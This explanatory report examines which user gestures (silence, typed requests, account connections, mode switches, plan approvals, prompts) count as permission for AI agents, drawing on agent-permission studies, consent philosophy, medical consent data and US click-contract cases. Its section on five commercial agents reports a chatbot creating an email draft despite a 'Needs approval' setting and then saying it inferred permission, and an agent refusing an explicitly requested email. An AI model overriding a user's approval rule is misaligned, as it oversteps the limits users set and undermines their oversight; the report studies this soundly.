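# Which user actions should count as permission for an AI agent to act

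## What do AI agents now treat as a user's permission?

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment such as a web browser, a folder of files or an email account. This definition is close to the one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). Agents send messages, spend money, delete files and accept terms for the people who use them. Each of those acts rests on something the person did earlier, such as typing a request, pressing "Allow", accepting a plan or changing a setting. In this report, a gesture is any observable act of this kind. An agent's act has authorization when a gesture permitted it, whether or not the user likes the result. The scope of a permission is the set of acts, objects, amounts and times it covers.

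### Agents and tool calls

The AI model in an agent only produces output. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for one operation, such as searching for flights to Lisbon on a given date or charging $400 to a card. Software around the model runs the operation and returns the result, and the model writes the next call. Granados (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, contrasts this with a model that has no tools, which lists the steps for the user to carry out.

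*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used products, and included only systems that had write access to a computer and could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own. Twelve are chat applications, five work mainly through a browser or the device itself, and thirteen automate business workflows. Even the least independent of them can do several things per instruction, so either a single user action counts as permission for all of those things or the agent has to stop and ask.

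Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in 2024 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. An airline or an email provider publishes a list of its tools in a common format, the agent's application passes the list to the model, and the model chooses which tools to use. The current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), therefore describes tools as "model-controlled". It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but doesn't require it, because it uses the word SHOULD rather than MUST. It also leaves the design of any approval screen to whoever builds the application.

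MCP specifies how a call is sent, but what counts as permission for it is a product decision. Feng and colleagues argue more generally that an agent's autonomy, the extent to which developers design it to run without its user, is separate from its skill. A very able agent may still have to consult its user before every step. The paper classifies agents by the user's role, which ranges from operator, who drives the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer.

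### Gate, evidence and legal fact

A user's action can serve three functions: getting the software to allow a call, providing evidence of what the user wants, and creating a legal fact, such as a contract with a hotel. *The Authority Problem*, a commentary on shopping agents by the law firm FBT Gibbons, warns against confusing these functions, because proof that a linked account acted does not prove that its owner intended the purchase.

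*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent booking a holiday that may browse for recommendations, search for flights and message an airline's own agent. Suppose, similarly, that a user types "book my flight and hotel in Lisbon, up to $900" and connects an email account and a payment card. The agent finds a flight and a room for $810. It could then take four more actions. It could buy the $45 travel insurance offered on the airline's checkout page. It could accept the hotel's cancellation terms, which someone must do before the hotel will take the booking. It could check bank records to see whether the card can cover the charge. And it could send the arrival time to a colleague who, judging by the inbox, seems to be going to the same meeting and might want to know.

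The access the user has granted makes nearly all of this possible. An agent with a connected card can buy the insurance as easily as the flight. The user never connected a bank, but if statements arrive by email, an agent connected to the inbox can read them. If that connection includes sending, the agent can also email the note to the colleague.

The typed sentence is much patchier evidence of permission. Insurance fits under the $900 but is neither a flight nor a hotel. Every hotel room comes with cancellation terms, so a request for a room plausibly covers accepting some, though perhaps not non-refundable ones. Nothing in the sentence points to bank records or colleagues. If the agent went ahead anyway, without an attacker steering it, that would be overreach, an action beyond what the request authorized. The legal position is different, since a click on the hotel's "I accept" may bind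 the user whatever they intended.

### From silence to a fingerprint

Products and proposals now treat at least eight things as a user's permission. Ranked roughly by how directly each ties the user to a particular act, they range from silence (the least direct) to a fingerprint (the most direct).

Silence is the weakest form of permission, because it shows only that nobody objected. A user leaves a default alone, or does not notice that a decision came up, and the software proceeds. In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) studied browsing agents on mock websites with cookie banners, which ask people to choose whether to allow tracking. An agent may answer the banner without the user knowing that it appeared, and the site then has a "consent" that no person gave. Proactive agents also rely on silence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) presents an app in which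 Claude works as a proactive agent, in a research preview that opened by waitlist to paying US subscribers on 21 October. When an agent starts work by itself, the user has signed up for the service but has not requested that work.

A typed request reveals more about the user's purpose than any other action, but often very little about how the agent should achieve it. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose that submitting a task should also count as formal permission, implicitly authorizing only the operations that the task implies. A request to send Bob $100 would authorize that transfer but not others. Someone or something still has to work out what a task implies, such as whether the Lisbon request covers insurance.

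Connecting an account feels weightier, because the user signs in and approves a consent screen, the page on which an application asks for access. The screen usually relies on OAuth, a standard that lets one application act inside another without the user handing over a password. Chen (2026), in *Authorization use cases*, a draft for the internet's standards body, points out that OAuth mainly assumes a person who is present and approves a fixed list of permissions up front, whereas an agent told to "plan my business trip" may break that into many separate actions. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that agents may also keep operating long after the user's first interaction, which makes refresh tokens (credentials that renew access without a new sign-in) more important. Connecting a payment card shows that the user wants the agent to be able to pay for something, but it doesn't show what for.

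A mode switch changes how the agent gets permission for everything that follows. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced one in March for the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asked before every file write and shell command. In auto mode, Claude makes those decisions for the user. This is auto-review, in which a model decides whether an action may run. Claude Code also has a bypass mode with no reviewer. Choosing a mode shows how much interruption or risk the user will accept, but not whether they would approve any particular action.

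A standing rule is narrower, since it covers one kind of action and sets the answer (allow, ask or never) in advance. But the stored rule can be broader than what the user thought they were approving. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines the source code of eight production agents to trace how an approval becomes stored state that can be reused. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, saves a rule for just the root of an approved command, such as `chmod`, which changes who may open or run a file. That rule can still apply after the user no longer cares about the particular file they were working on.

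Plan approval means accepting a proposed course of action before any step runs. In Feng and colleagues' collaborator role, the user edits the plan; in the consultant role, the user asks for changes and the agent redrafts it. In both roles the user sees how the agent intends to reach the goal, at least as far as the plan spells this out. Approving a Lisbon plan that listed $45 of insurance would settle whether the user had permitted that purchase. People also seem to take plans seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single-action requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

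A permission prompt asks the user to allow or deny one action, such as a charge or a message, before it runs. A click on "Allow" therefore seems to be very specific evidence of permission. But the user is judging a request that they did not frame, as Emerson (2026) notes in *User-Mediated Credential Delivery* when discussing one protocol for such confirmations. The click may show little more than agreement with the agent's description.

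A fingerprint or password adds evidence of who gave the approval. This matters more with agents because a browser agent can click buttons, including in principle the button that approves its own next step, but it cannot provide a fingerprint. A password is weaker evidence if the browser has saved it. Neither is better evidence than a click of what the user understood.

A typed request reveals more about the user's purpose than most other user actions, which helps explain why so many designs try to infer permission from it. Products on the market mostly rely on more formal controls. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) looked at 21 production agents as of April 2026 and found that 14 had policies specified in advance, 15 had approval at run time and 16 had settings for what the agent can reach.

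### Between the gesture and the action

A user's action has no effect as permission until software turns it into a rule and checks the agent's actions against that rule. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examines how research proposals and commercial products do this. It focuses on user-level permissions, which are rules that can differ between users. A product-level rule might stop an agent from sending passport details to anyone except recognized airlines. That rule is wrong for a user who wants a specialty travel agency to have the details, or for one who wants nobody to have them.

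Between April and early June 2026 they gathered 30 papers and proposals, dropped nine outside their scope, and read the remaining 21 closely: eight peer-reviewed publications, 12 preprints and one open-source system without a paper. (These are different from Wang and colleagues' 21 production systems.) The resulting taxonomy has three stages. In specification, the user states a policy. In derivation, the system turns that statement into the policy it keeps internally. In enforcement, the system detects actions that break the policy. For the Lisbon user, typing "up to $900" is specification, converting the phrase into a limit on charges is derivation, and comparing each charge with the limit is enforcement.

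At the specification stage, five of the 21 systems give the user no way to state a policy. Six accept plain language, five offer a fixed menu such as "Always", "Once" or "Never", three use security labels that mark data as private or public, and two accept structured rules. One, AgentSpec, lets users write their own code as a policy. AC4A counts twice because it accepts both plain language and menu choices.

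The systems differ most in how they derive a policy from what the user provides. Nine can apply the user's policy exactly as stated, two translate it by a fixed procedure, four use a model to compile the user's explicit statement into rules, and seven can use a model to predict the policy from the request or its context, with some overlap between the groups. As an example of prediction, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a user study on what influences people's permission decisions and presents an assistant that predicts a user's later answers from a limited set of earlier ones. Even when such a prediction is accurate, it is the system's estimate that the user would give permission, not an action by which the user gave it.

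Twelve systems check actions with ordinary code instead of a model, so the same action under the same policy gets the same answer. Three of the twelve, IsolateGPT, GAAP and PRUDENTIA, also have the user judge actions as they come up. Other systems use a model to judge actions or to write the checking code, and one relies on the agent to comply.

Michael and Roesner checked whether systems require little user effort, ground their policies formally, and enforce them deterministically. Twelve systems meet the first criterion, eleven the second, and twelve the third, but none meets all three. AC4A and PRUDENTIA come closest, but AC4A lacks a concrete formal system behind its policies, and PRUDENTIA prompts the user too often.

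Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Another two update their policies from the user's allow-or-deny choices and provide no way to prevent or reverse the update, so a single "Allow" can become a standing rule that the user never set. Most of the proposals also assume that the agent's provider is trustworthy. Only GAAP accounts for a provider that the user might want to keep data from.

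### Five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. They set up clean accounts and gave each agent a small permission where the product allowed one, such as access to a test Gmail account or a desktop folder. They asked for tasks like drafting and sending an email, and repeated them under every available setting. Then they revoked the permission and checked whether the revocation worked.

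| Agent | What the user could set | What happened when the agent acted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | It asked the user, but under "Needs approval" a model sometimes decided without notice |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Access to a folder, including deletion | It asked the user; old sessions kept their permissions |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | No approval in advance | It asked the user about every action under a permission |
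| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | It acted in a remote browser with no chance to approve or deny |
| Codex (desktop) | Auto-review on or off for the whole session | It asked the user, or a model decided if auto-review was on |

With draft creation set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed a tool call tagged as requiring no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the log is solid evidence that the approval never happened. The researchers reproduced the behaviour on at least three occasions across June and July and disclosed it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could prevent it only by removing Claude's access to the tool entirely.

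This instance did almost no harm. A draft isn't sent to anyone, and drafting an email was part of the task, so one could argue that the typed request authorized it. But the user had also set a standing rule to ask first, and the software followed the request instead without telling them. That is tolerable for a draft but would be much less so for a purchase.

Claude Cowork, which works on files on the user's computer, gave users no way within the app to revoke permission to read or delete files in a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the history and kept it when reopened, contrary to the app's own warning. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could permanently revoke it only through operating-system controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

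ChatGPT was at both extremes, depending on the mode. In chat mode, it required approval for every action associated with a permission, and the researchers found no way to grant approval beforehand. In agent mode, which gives the model control of a remote browser, they found no permissions to set, and the agent freely did things that needed permission locally, such as opening Gmail. An automated check could also override explicit approval. ChatGPT refused to send an email that the researchers had requested, because the email's text imitated a common attack on agents.

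Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had the most transparent auto-review. The setting was visible and off by default, and users could disable it at any time. When turned on, it applied to every tool in the session, so users could not let a model approve file edits while still approving network access themselves.

Michael and Roesner studied only five closed-source products from two companies, and had to infer the internals from outside. Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang's *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026), a landscape analysis of 18 web agents, found similar problems in a larger sample. As Michael and Roesner summarize it, Zhang and Wang found permissions that were too coarse, options for revocation that were deceptive or missing, and a disconnect between the "interaction-level" authorization that users select and the "system-level" authorization that takes effect. The self-approved draft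 is an example of this disconnect, because the user selected "Needs approval" but the system did not apply it.

### Changes since June 2026

Part of the walkthrough is already out of date. In auto mode, an automated check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones while Claude looks for another route. Anthropic made the mode generally available in Claude Code on 10 July, and made it the default there for new sessions on the individual and Team plans from 14 August. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would start rolling out the following week as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic defends the Claude Code change by citing tests in which the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

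The undisclosed exception that Michael and Roesner recorded in the chatbot has therefore become the announced default for most of Anthropic's apps. This partly answers their objection, because users can see an announced default, and Claude Code users can switch out of it. It also changes which user action counts as permission. In March, a user had to choose auto mode. From August, Claude Code users on the affected plans who had never set a mode received a notice in the product, and their new sessions then started in auto mode. Users with a different default might see a one-time prompt about switching, and defaults set by a Team administrator did not change. For users who only got the notice, leaving the setting unchanged counts as permission to let a model decide. If the Lisbon user is in a similar position in another Claude app, they may never be asked about the $45 insurance, because the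 automated check can pass the purchase as safe.

Auto mode also changes what other user actions permit. While it is on, Claude Code suspends standing rules broad enough to let any code run, such as one that allows every Python command, and restores them when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user types an explicit request. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

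## What makes an act consent and not just a click?

A company can count any gesture as permission in its product, but a user who makes that gesture may not have really permitted anything. Medical ethicists have worked on this problem for decades, because a surgeon needs a patient's agreement before operating and a hospital needs a record of that agreement, but the record can exist even if the patient never agreed.

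### Authorization and paperwork

Faden and Beauchamp (1986) argue in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* that "informed consent" has two very different meanings. In one, it is an autonomous authorization. A patient gives it by intentionally authorizing a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by other people. The understanding only has to be substantial, since nobody understands an operation completely.

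People who authorize something also take on some responsibility for it and give someone else the right to carry it out, and they must understand that they are doing so. A patient may submit to a doctor's orders without authorizing them, much as a child submits to punishment by a school principal.

In the other meaning, informed consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Those rules may require a signature, a list of risks, a witness or a day's wait, all of which are easier to check than what a patient understood. Faden and Beauchamp cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form is valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if this patient did not. In their opposite example, a 19-year-old agrees to donate a kidney to her injured twin after years of expecting such a choice and detailed discussions with the transplant team. Her decision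 is about as autonomous as a decision can be, but it does not count as consent under the state's rules because the age of consent for surgery there is 21.

An "Allow" button is part of the product's rules, since the software checks only that a click happened. Suppose the Lisbon user is scrolling when a dialog about the $45 travel insurance appears under the cursor, and the click lands on "Allow". The click satisfies the rule, but the user did not intend it or know what it was for. Even a deliberate click can fail to be consent if the user cannot understand the dialog or its design steers people away from refusing. As in the twin's case, a product's rules can also block an act the user has authorized. ChatGPT, for example, refused to send an email that the researchers Michael and Roesner had explicitly requested.

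For Faden and Beauchamp, one set of rules is better than another, other things being equal, if it produces more real authorizations, blocks fewer of them, and lets through fewer approvals that only look real. By this test, a one-second delay before "Allow" becomes clickable is probably an improvement, since it would stop some accidental clicks and turn away almost nobody. No particular success rate makes a set of rules acceptable. Faden and Beauchamp accept that cost and practicality can justify rules that depart from real authorization, but they put the burden of proof on whoever defends the departure.

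Faden and Beauchamp's account does not require disclosure, because a physician who becomes a patient may already know everything relevant. A programmer can similarly authorize a command from its text alone, while a novice who clicks the same button may authorize very little. The account also does not require a decision about every step. A patient can autonomously leave all treatment decisions to the doctor, so a user could authorize a model to approve actions in their place, provided the user understood what they were handing over. Someone who kept a default because they missed the notice about it did not have that understanding. Faden and Beauchamp reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, on historical grounds, but they grant that the idea could extend to withdrawing money or hiring a human agent.

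### Choosing and saying so

Philosophers also disagree about what consent is. On the mental view it is a state of mind, and on the behavioural view it needs some outward behaviour.

Hurd (2005), in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of a book by the legal scholar Peter Westen, argues that consent is a state of mind and that words and gestures are only evidence of it. Hurd reasons that consent can turn a trespass into a dinner party because it is an exercise of a person's autonomy, and that autonomous choices are mental. Hurd's most persuasive case concerns people who are paralysed and cannot speak. If consent required a signal, they could never make another person's touch consensual by welcoming it, and Hurd thinks it would be cruel to tell them so.

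On the mental view, the accidental click is not consent, because the user made no choice. Hurd's nearest parallel is *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, an 1891 Massachusetts case about an immigrant who held out her arm in a vaccination line. As Hurd tells it, she did not realize she was about to get an injection, and the doctor had no reason to doubt that she agreed. Hurd would excuse the doctor without calling the injection justified, which means that a wrong occurred but nobody was to blame. By the same reasoning, a company whose software relied on a normal-looking click may be blameless, but the user still has a fair claim to a refund of the $45.

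Suppose the user silently hopes the agent will tell the colleague when they land, and the agent does. On Hurd's view, an act does not wrong a person who has really chosen it, even if they never said so. Someone who acted without good evidence of that choice would still be culpable for taking the risk, but at most for an attempted wrong.

Whether a user has consented can depend on which state of mind counts as consent. Westen accepts a desire for the thing, a preference for it under the circumstances, or even indifference that leaves the matter to others. Larry Alexander, another defender of the mental view, requires an intention to give up any complaint. A user who likes the idea of the colleague knowing but still wants to be asked before an agent writes in their name has not consented in Alexander's sense.

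Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, defends the behavioural view against Alexander, who compares consent to abandoning property. A woman who leaves a faulty lawn mower in her driveway, intending never to reclaim it, has abandoned it through that intention, and Alexander thinks consent works the same way. Dougherty replies with the example of Harriet, who forgets her scarf at Ian's party, privately decides it isn't worth fetching, then changes her mind and asks for it back. The scarf is still hers, but she would already have lost it if her private decision had been enough to abandon it. This is a good argument when applied to AI agents, because people change their minds several times while reviewing a draft email, and an agent that acted on their first private decision would deprive them of the later ones.

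Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* sets out another argument, from Dougherty's later book. Dougherty argues that consent matters morally because the person who received it can point to it when the giver demands a justification, and nobody can point to an unspoken wish. On this view, the note to the colleague went out without consent, even if the user was delighted. That need not be a serious offence on the behavioural view, since Dougherty's 2019 paper separates whether an act is permissible from how bad it is. Sending a note that the user welcomes, but didn't ask for, can be a far smaller wrong than sending one that the user would have hated.

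Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept that a promise has to be communicated but deny that consent does. Other philosophers combine the two views. Some require both outward behaviour and a matching attitude, while Victor Tadros, as Dougherty describes his position, requires an attempt to communicate, whether or not it succeeds. An accidental click fails both of these tests, and so does a silent wish.

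Dougherty holds that people have to act deliberately in order to consent, so an accidental click isn't consent. But Dougherty also holds that the public meaning of a person's act can override their private intention about what they consented to. Woodard asks why people who can permit a particular act by mistake can't also consent by mistake, and reports that Dougherty is tentatively willing to accept that they can. If they can, an accidental click might count as permission for the insurance.

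Hurd and Dougherty disagree about whether a user who silently wished for an act has been wronged by it. But they agree that nobody should act on a guess, which matters for products that predict what a user would approve. Westen calls the nearest legal idea hypothetical consent. In Hurd's summary, the law treats an unconscious accident victim as having agreed to a transfusion that they would have accepted if able to decide. Westen classes this as imputed consent, which the law supplies because the person gave none. Unlike the accident victim, the Lisbon user can usually answer a question.

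### When the two sides meant different things

Suppose an agent displays "Clean up 212 old drafts?" and the user clicks "Yes", expecting the agent to archive them. The agent deletes them instead. It isn't obvious what the user consented to.

Consent covers kinds of act, and each kind includes countless variations. Manson, in an essay also called *The Scope of Consent*, points out that a patient who agrees to a blood test permits the use of a syringe made in Scotland without ever having thought about where syringes come from. Similarly, a request for five red apples leaves open which red apples to bring but does not cover green ones. For this reason Manson calls the idea of "fully informed" consent nonsense, and a list of everything the user had in mind can't settle what they permitted. The hard part is saying which unknown details matter. A detail doesn't matter just because it would have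 changed the person's mind, since people often regret a permission once they learn more, and the regret does not cancel it.

Under two of the principles that Woodard takes from Dougherty's book, the user's permission does not cover the deletion. The first limits consent to what the user intended to permit, and the second to what the other party correctly understood the user to be permitting. Dougherty rejects both because they make the user's intention a necessary condition for consent. In Woodard's version of the objection, someone lends a friend a summer home and says "Please, bring your dog!", believing that the dog is a golden retriever when it is a Labrador. The friend may surely bring it, even if the homeowner privately meant to keep Labradors out.

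Dougherty instead proposes a Due Diligence Principle, quoted by Ichikawa (2022) in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*. Consent that hasn't been withdrawn covers an act if the evidence sufficiently supports interpreting the person who gave it as intending to cover that act. Both the evidence already available to the other party and the evidence they would have after making the inquiries they ought to make must support that interpretation. Evidence counts only if both parties must reasonably accept that it is relevant, and how much is enough depends partly on how serious a misunderstanding would be.

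On this principle, whether the click permits deletion depends on the dialog's wording. If the dialog had read "Permanently delete 212 drafts?", the permission would cover the deletion even if the user had only skimmed it. But "clean up" supports deletion only weakly, deletion may be irreversible, and the agent could have resolved the ambiguity with one more question, so the permission does not cover it. The agent may also have access to years of email showing how this user treats old drafts. That history supports deletion only if the user must reasonably accept it as relevant to this click, and many users might not.

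Ichikawa objects that the principle fails to separate whether someone consented from whether the other party checked. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in English so faltering that the doctor can't be sure what they meant. On Dougherty's principle, the consent does not yet cover the biopsy. If the doctor later learns more about how the patient speaks and concludes that the patient did mean a biopsy, the consent covers it, although the patient has done nothing more. Ichikawa would say that the patient had consented all along and that the doctor had a separate duty to make sure. Woodard objects instead that the principle is very hard to apply, because it requires judgments about conventions, personal history, stakes and what is reasonable.

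Ichikawa's version fits agents better because acting without permission and acting without checking are different faults, and a developer would fix them differently. If an agent deleted the drafts just because it was told to "clean up," and the user did want them gone, the agent would have had permission but still failed to check.

The Lisbon request raises a related problem because it leaves many steps unmentioned. On Westen's account of constructive consent, as Hurd summarizes it, consent to one thing counts as consent to whatever is objectively a means to it or an incident of it. An amateur hockey player who steps onto the rink constructively consents to being cross-checked, even though that is a foul, because everyone knows it happens. By this test, consent to booking a hotel room covers accepting some cancellation terms, which is a means to booking, but not buying travel insurance, which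 is an optional extra.

### How much patients understand

Autonomous authorization requires substantial understanding, and researchers have measured how much people understand when they give medical consent. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2015) pooled 103 studies of 135 groups, mostly adult patients in clinical trials and parents or guardians of child participants.

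| What participants understood or could do | Pooled share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| The nature of the study (that they were taking part in research) | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| Potential risks and side-effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
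| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
| The trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| Success was uncertain (no "therapeutic misconception") | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2 |
| Name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomization | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

On average, about a quarter of participants did not understand that they could leave, and nearly half could not name a single risk, though results varied considerably between studies. Some researchers questioned people straight after the consent process and others waited years, so forgetting may explain part of the shortfall. Later testing was associated with lower scores on confidentiality and on naming a risk.

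The figures may also be too high. People who answered open-ended questions did worse than people who chose from a list of answers when asked about the study's purpose, voluntariness and the freedom to withdraw, and when asked to name a risk. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the lists inflate scores because people don't have to put their understanding into words. If so, asking users to say in their own words what an agent is about to do would be a much stricter test than an "I understand" box.

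Nguyen and colleagues found no improvement in trial participants' understanding over 30 years. They suggest that understanding may have reached its ceiling, that trials may have become more complicated, that researchers may have made too little effort, or that their own analysis may have lacked the statistical power to find an improvement. A later review, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), again found that patients' comprehension was limited. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which better consent forms and longer discussions significantly raised understanding, while multimedia presentations did not. A permission prompt can copy the better form, but a long discussion is much harder to copy.

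The percentages do not carry over to agents, since a $45 charge is simpler than a clinical trial. But patients had the most trouble with randomization and placebos, which concern how a trial works behind the scenes. Auto-review and standing rules similarly concern how an agent works behind the scenes. Most users may well understand "pay $45" while far fewer understand that a model would be deciding which payments to ask them about, though the medical data can't show this.

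### Consent as a waiver

One response to these figures is to try harder to inform people, but Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill think the demand for full information was itself a mistake.

O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, points out that people consent to something under a description. Their consent does not automatically extend to what the description implies, to its consequences or to its finer details. A patient may agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive bad news. Adding fine print does not solve this, because patients already face more information than they can absorb. Silence does not establish consent to these things either, because people who don't object may not have noticed what was happening or may fear the consequences of objecting.

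Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, argue that consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. They treat consent as waiving particular obligations, prohibitions and rights. A patient who consents to an operation waives the rule against cutting them, for this surgeon and this procedure, and keeps every other protection. Their communication must meet norms such as intelligibility, relevance, accuracy and honesty, but the surgeon does not have to share everything they know. *Advance research directives*, an article that draws on this account, adds that the waiver also affects third parties, because a bystander no longer has any duty to stop the surgeon. The bank and the hotel are in a rather similar position when an agent books a room with the user's consent.

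The Lisbon user has waived the rule against charging their card, but only for a flight and a hotel costing up to $900, and has not waived the rule against reading their bank records. To consent to the charge, they don't need to know which payment processor handles it, just as the patient doesn't need to know about the Scottish syringe.

Ordinary people also seem to consider consent valid when it is based on only broad information, at least in one medical setting. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, a 2026 experiment, participants rated the validity of a woman's consent to donating eggs for research on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 6.49 when she had received specific information, 5.79 when she had received only broad information, and 4.87 when she had received none.

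The waiver account still requires some understanding. Whether a message is intelligible depends on who is reading it, and people have to know roughly which protection they are giving up. That is easy with surgery, since everyone knows that strangers may not cut them open. It is harder when an agent asks to connect to an inbox, because many users have only a vague idea of what normally keeps software out of their email or what the agent could do with access.

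### What each view would ask of an agent

The insurance purchase shows how far apart these positions are in practice.

| Position | What it would take for the user to have permitted the $45 purchase |
|---|---|
| Autonomous authorization (Faden and Beauchamp) | The user intentionally authorizes it, broadly understands what they are buying, and does so free of manipulation |
| Institutional consent | The user does whatever the product's rules specify, such as clicking "Allow" |
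| Mental view (Hurd) | The user has actually chosen the purchase; a click is only evidence of that choice |
| Behavioural view (Dougherty) | The user deliberately does something that the evidence, including any the agent should have sought, supports reading as covering insurance |
| Waiver (Manson and O'Neill) | The user gets an honest, intelligible account of the charge and sets aside their objection to it |

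Software cannot observe a choice directly, so an agent can't use Hurd's standard to decide whether to proceed. The standard works better for deciding refunds and reversals after the user reports a mistake. The standards from Dougherty and from Manson and O'Neill are more useful to designers because both concern communication between the two sides.

Several of these writers would also require less for consent when the stakes are lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says an intervention may not go ahead on inadequately informed consent, at least when the intervention is substantial. Faden and Beauchamp ask whether minimal-risk procedures need consent requirements at all, and Dougherty's earlier work required actual communication only for high-stakes consent. Even people who agreed on what consent is would therefore require different actions from a user before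 an agent saved an email draft than before it paid for a non-refundable room.

Dougherty (2019) also raises the possibility that consent to the use of property depends partly on each society's conventions. Much of what agents handle is property, including money, and people have had only a few years to develop conventions about what a click lets an agent do with it. If Dougherty is right, the companies that decide what "Allow" means in their products are helping to set those conventions, and therefore helping to determine what users have morally permitted.

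## When does the law treat a click as agreement?

Courts have been ruling on clicks for more than twenty years, mostly because companies wanted to hold customers to terms the customers had never opened. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an outward act, but American contract law has long treated it mostly as an outward act.

### What the other side could infer

Under the objective theory of assent, a person agrees to a contract if their words or conduct would lead a reasonable person on the other side to think they agreed, whatever they privately intended. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Virginia's highest court enforced the sale of a farm for $50,000, written on the back of a restaurant bill, although the owner insisted he had been joking. Failing to read a contract is no defence either.

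The theory does keep a small mental element. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained that conduct shows assent only if the person intended the conduct and knew, or had reason to know, that the other side might infer assent from it. The Lisbon user clicked the insurance dialog by accident, so in principle the click should not bind them. But the accident would be hard to prove, because accidental and deliberate clicks look the same in the airline's log.

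Since hardly anyone reads online terms, most disputes depend on what the customer had reason to know. US courts ask whether the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and whether the user then did something that unambiguously showed agreement to them, such as clicking a button or ticking a box. The company has to prove both. It usually wants to enforce an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator and often rules out class actions, so the customer may admit to the purchase and dispute only the terms.

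### Four screens

In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people who had downloaded a free program called SmartDownload sued over data that it sent back to Netscape. The download page asked visitors to review and agree to a licence, but they could download the program without scrolling down to the request, which was below the "Download" button. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, refused to enforce the licence because of where the request appeared. Some of the same people had clicked "Yes" to a licence for Netscape's browser software, but the court ruled that this click did not cover a dispute about SmartDownload.

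The same court ruled for the company in *Meyer v. Uber* (2017). Spencer Meyer had signed up on an Android phone. The payment screen had a "Register" button and, a little below it, a line stating that by creating an account he agreed to the terms of service, with a blue, underlined link to them. The screen was uncluttered, and everything on it was visible without scrolling. Uber won because the line was close to the button and appeared just as Meyer was signing up. This made up for a mismatch in wording, since the line referred to "creating" an account and the button to registering.

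*Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022) concerned unwanted marketing calls to people who had used websites offering rewards such as gift cards. The Ninth Circuit found that the sites did not give adequate notice of their terms, because the notice was in tiny, barely legible grey type and the links were underlined but in the same grey. It also found that clicking the buttons, labelled "This is correct, Continue!" and "Continue", did not show agreement. Text nearby included the words "I understand and agree", but nothing told users that pressing a button would count as agreeing. The court pointed out that one sentence beginning "By clicking the Continue button, you agree" would have fixed this second problem.

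ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes, had something close to that sentence, but in the wrong place. Katherine Chabolla bought a trial in January 2020, at $39 for the first month and $79 a month afterwards. The company stopped charging her when the pandemic closed California's gyms, then resumed more than a year later, and she sued. To buy the trial she had gone through three sign-up screens:

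| Screen | Notice | Button she pressed | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By clicking "Sign up with Facebook" or "Continue", the user agrees to the terms | "Continue" | The notice was under the Facebook option, which someone signing up by email had no reason to read |
| 2 | "By signing up" the user agrees | "Continue" | Nothing told her that this button meant signing up |
| 3 | "I agree to the Terms of Use" | "Redeem now" | Nothing connected the button to the terms, and a nearby question about gift cards confused its meaning |

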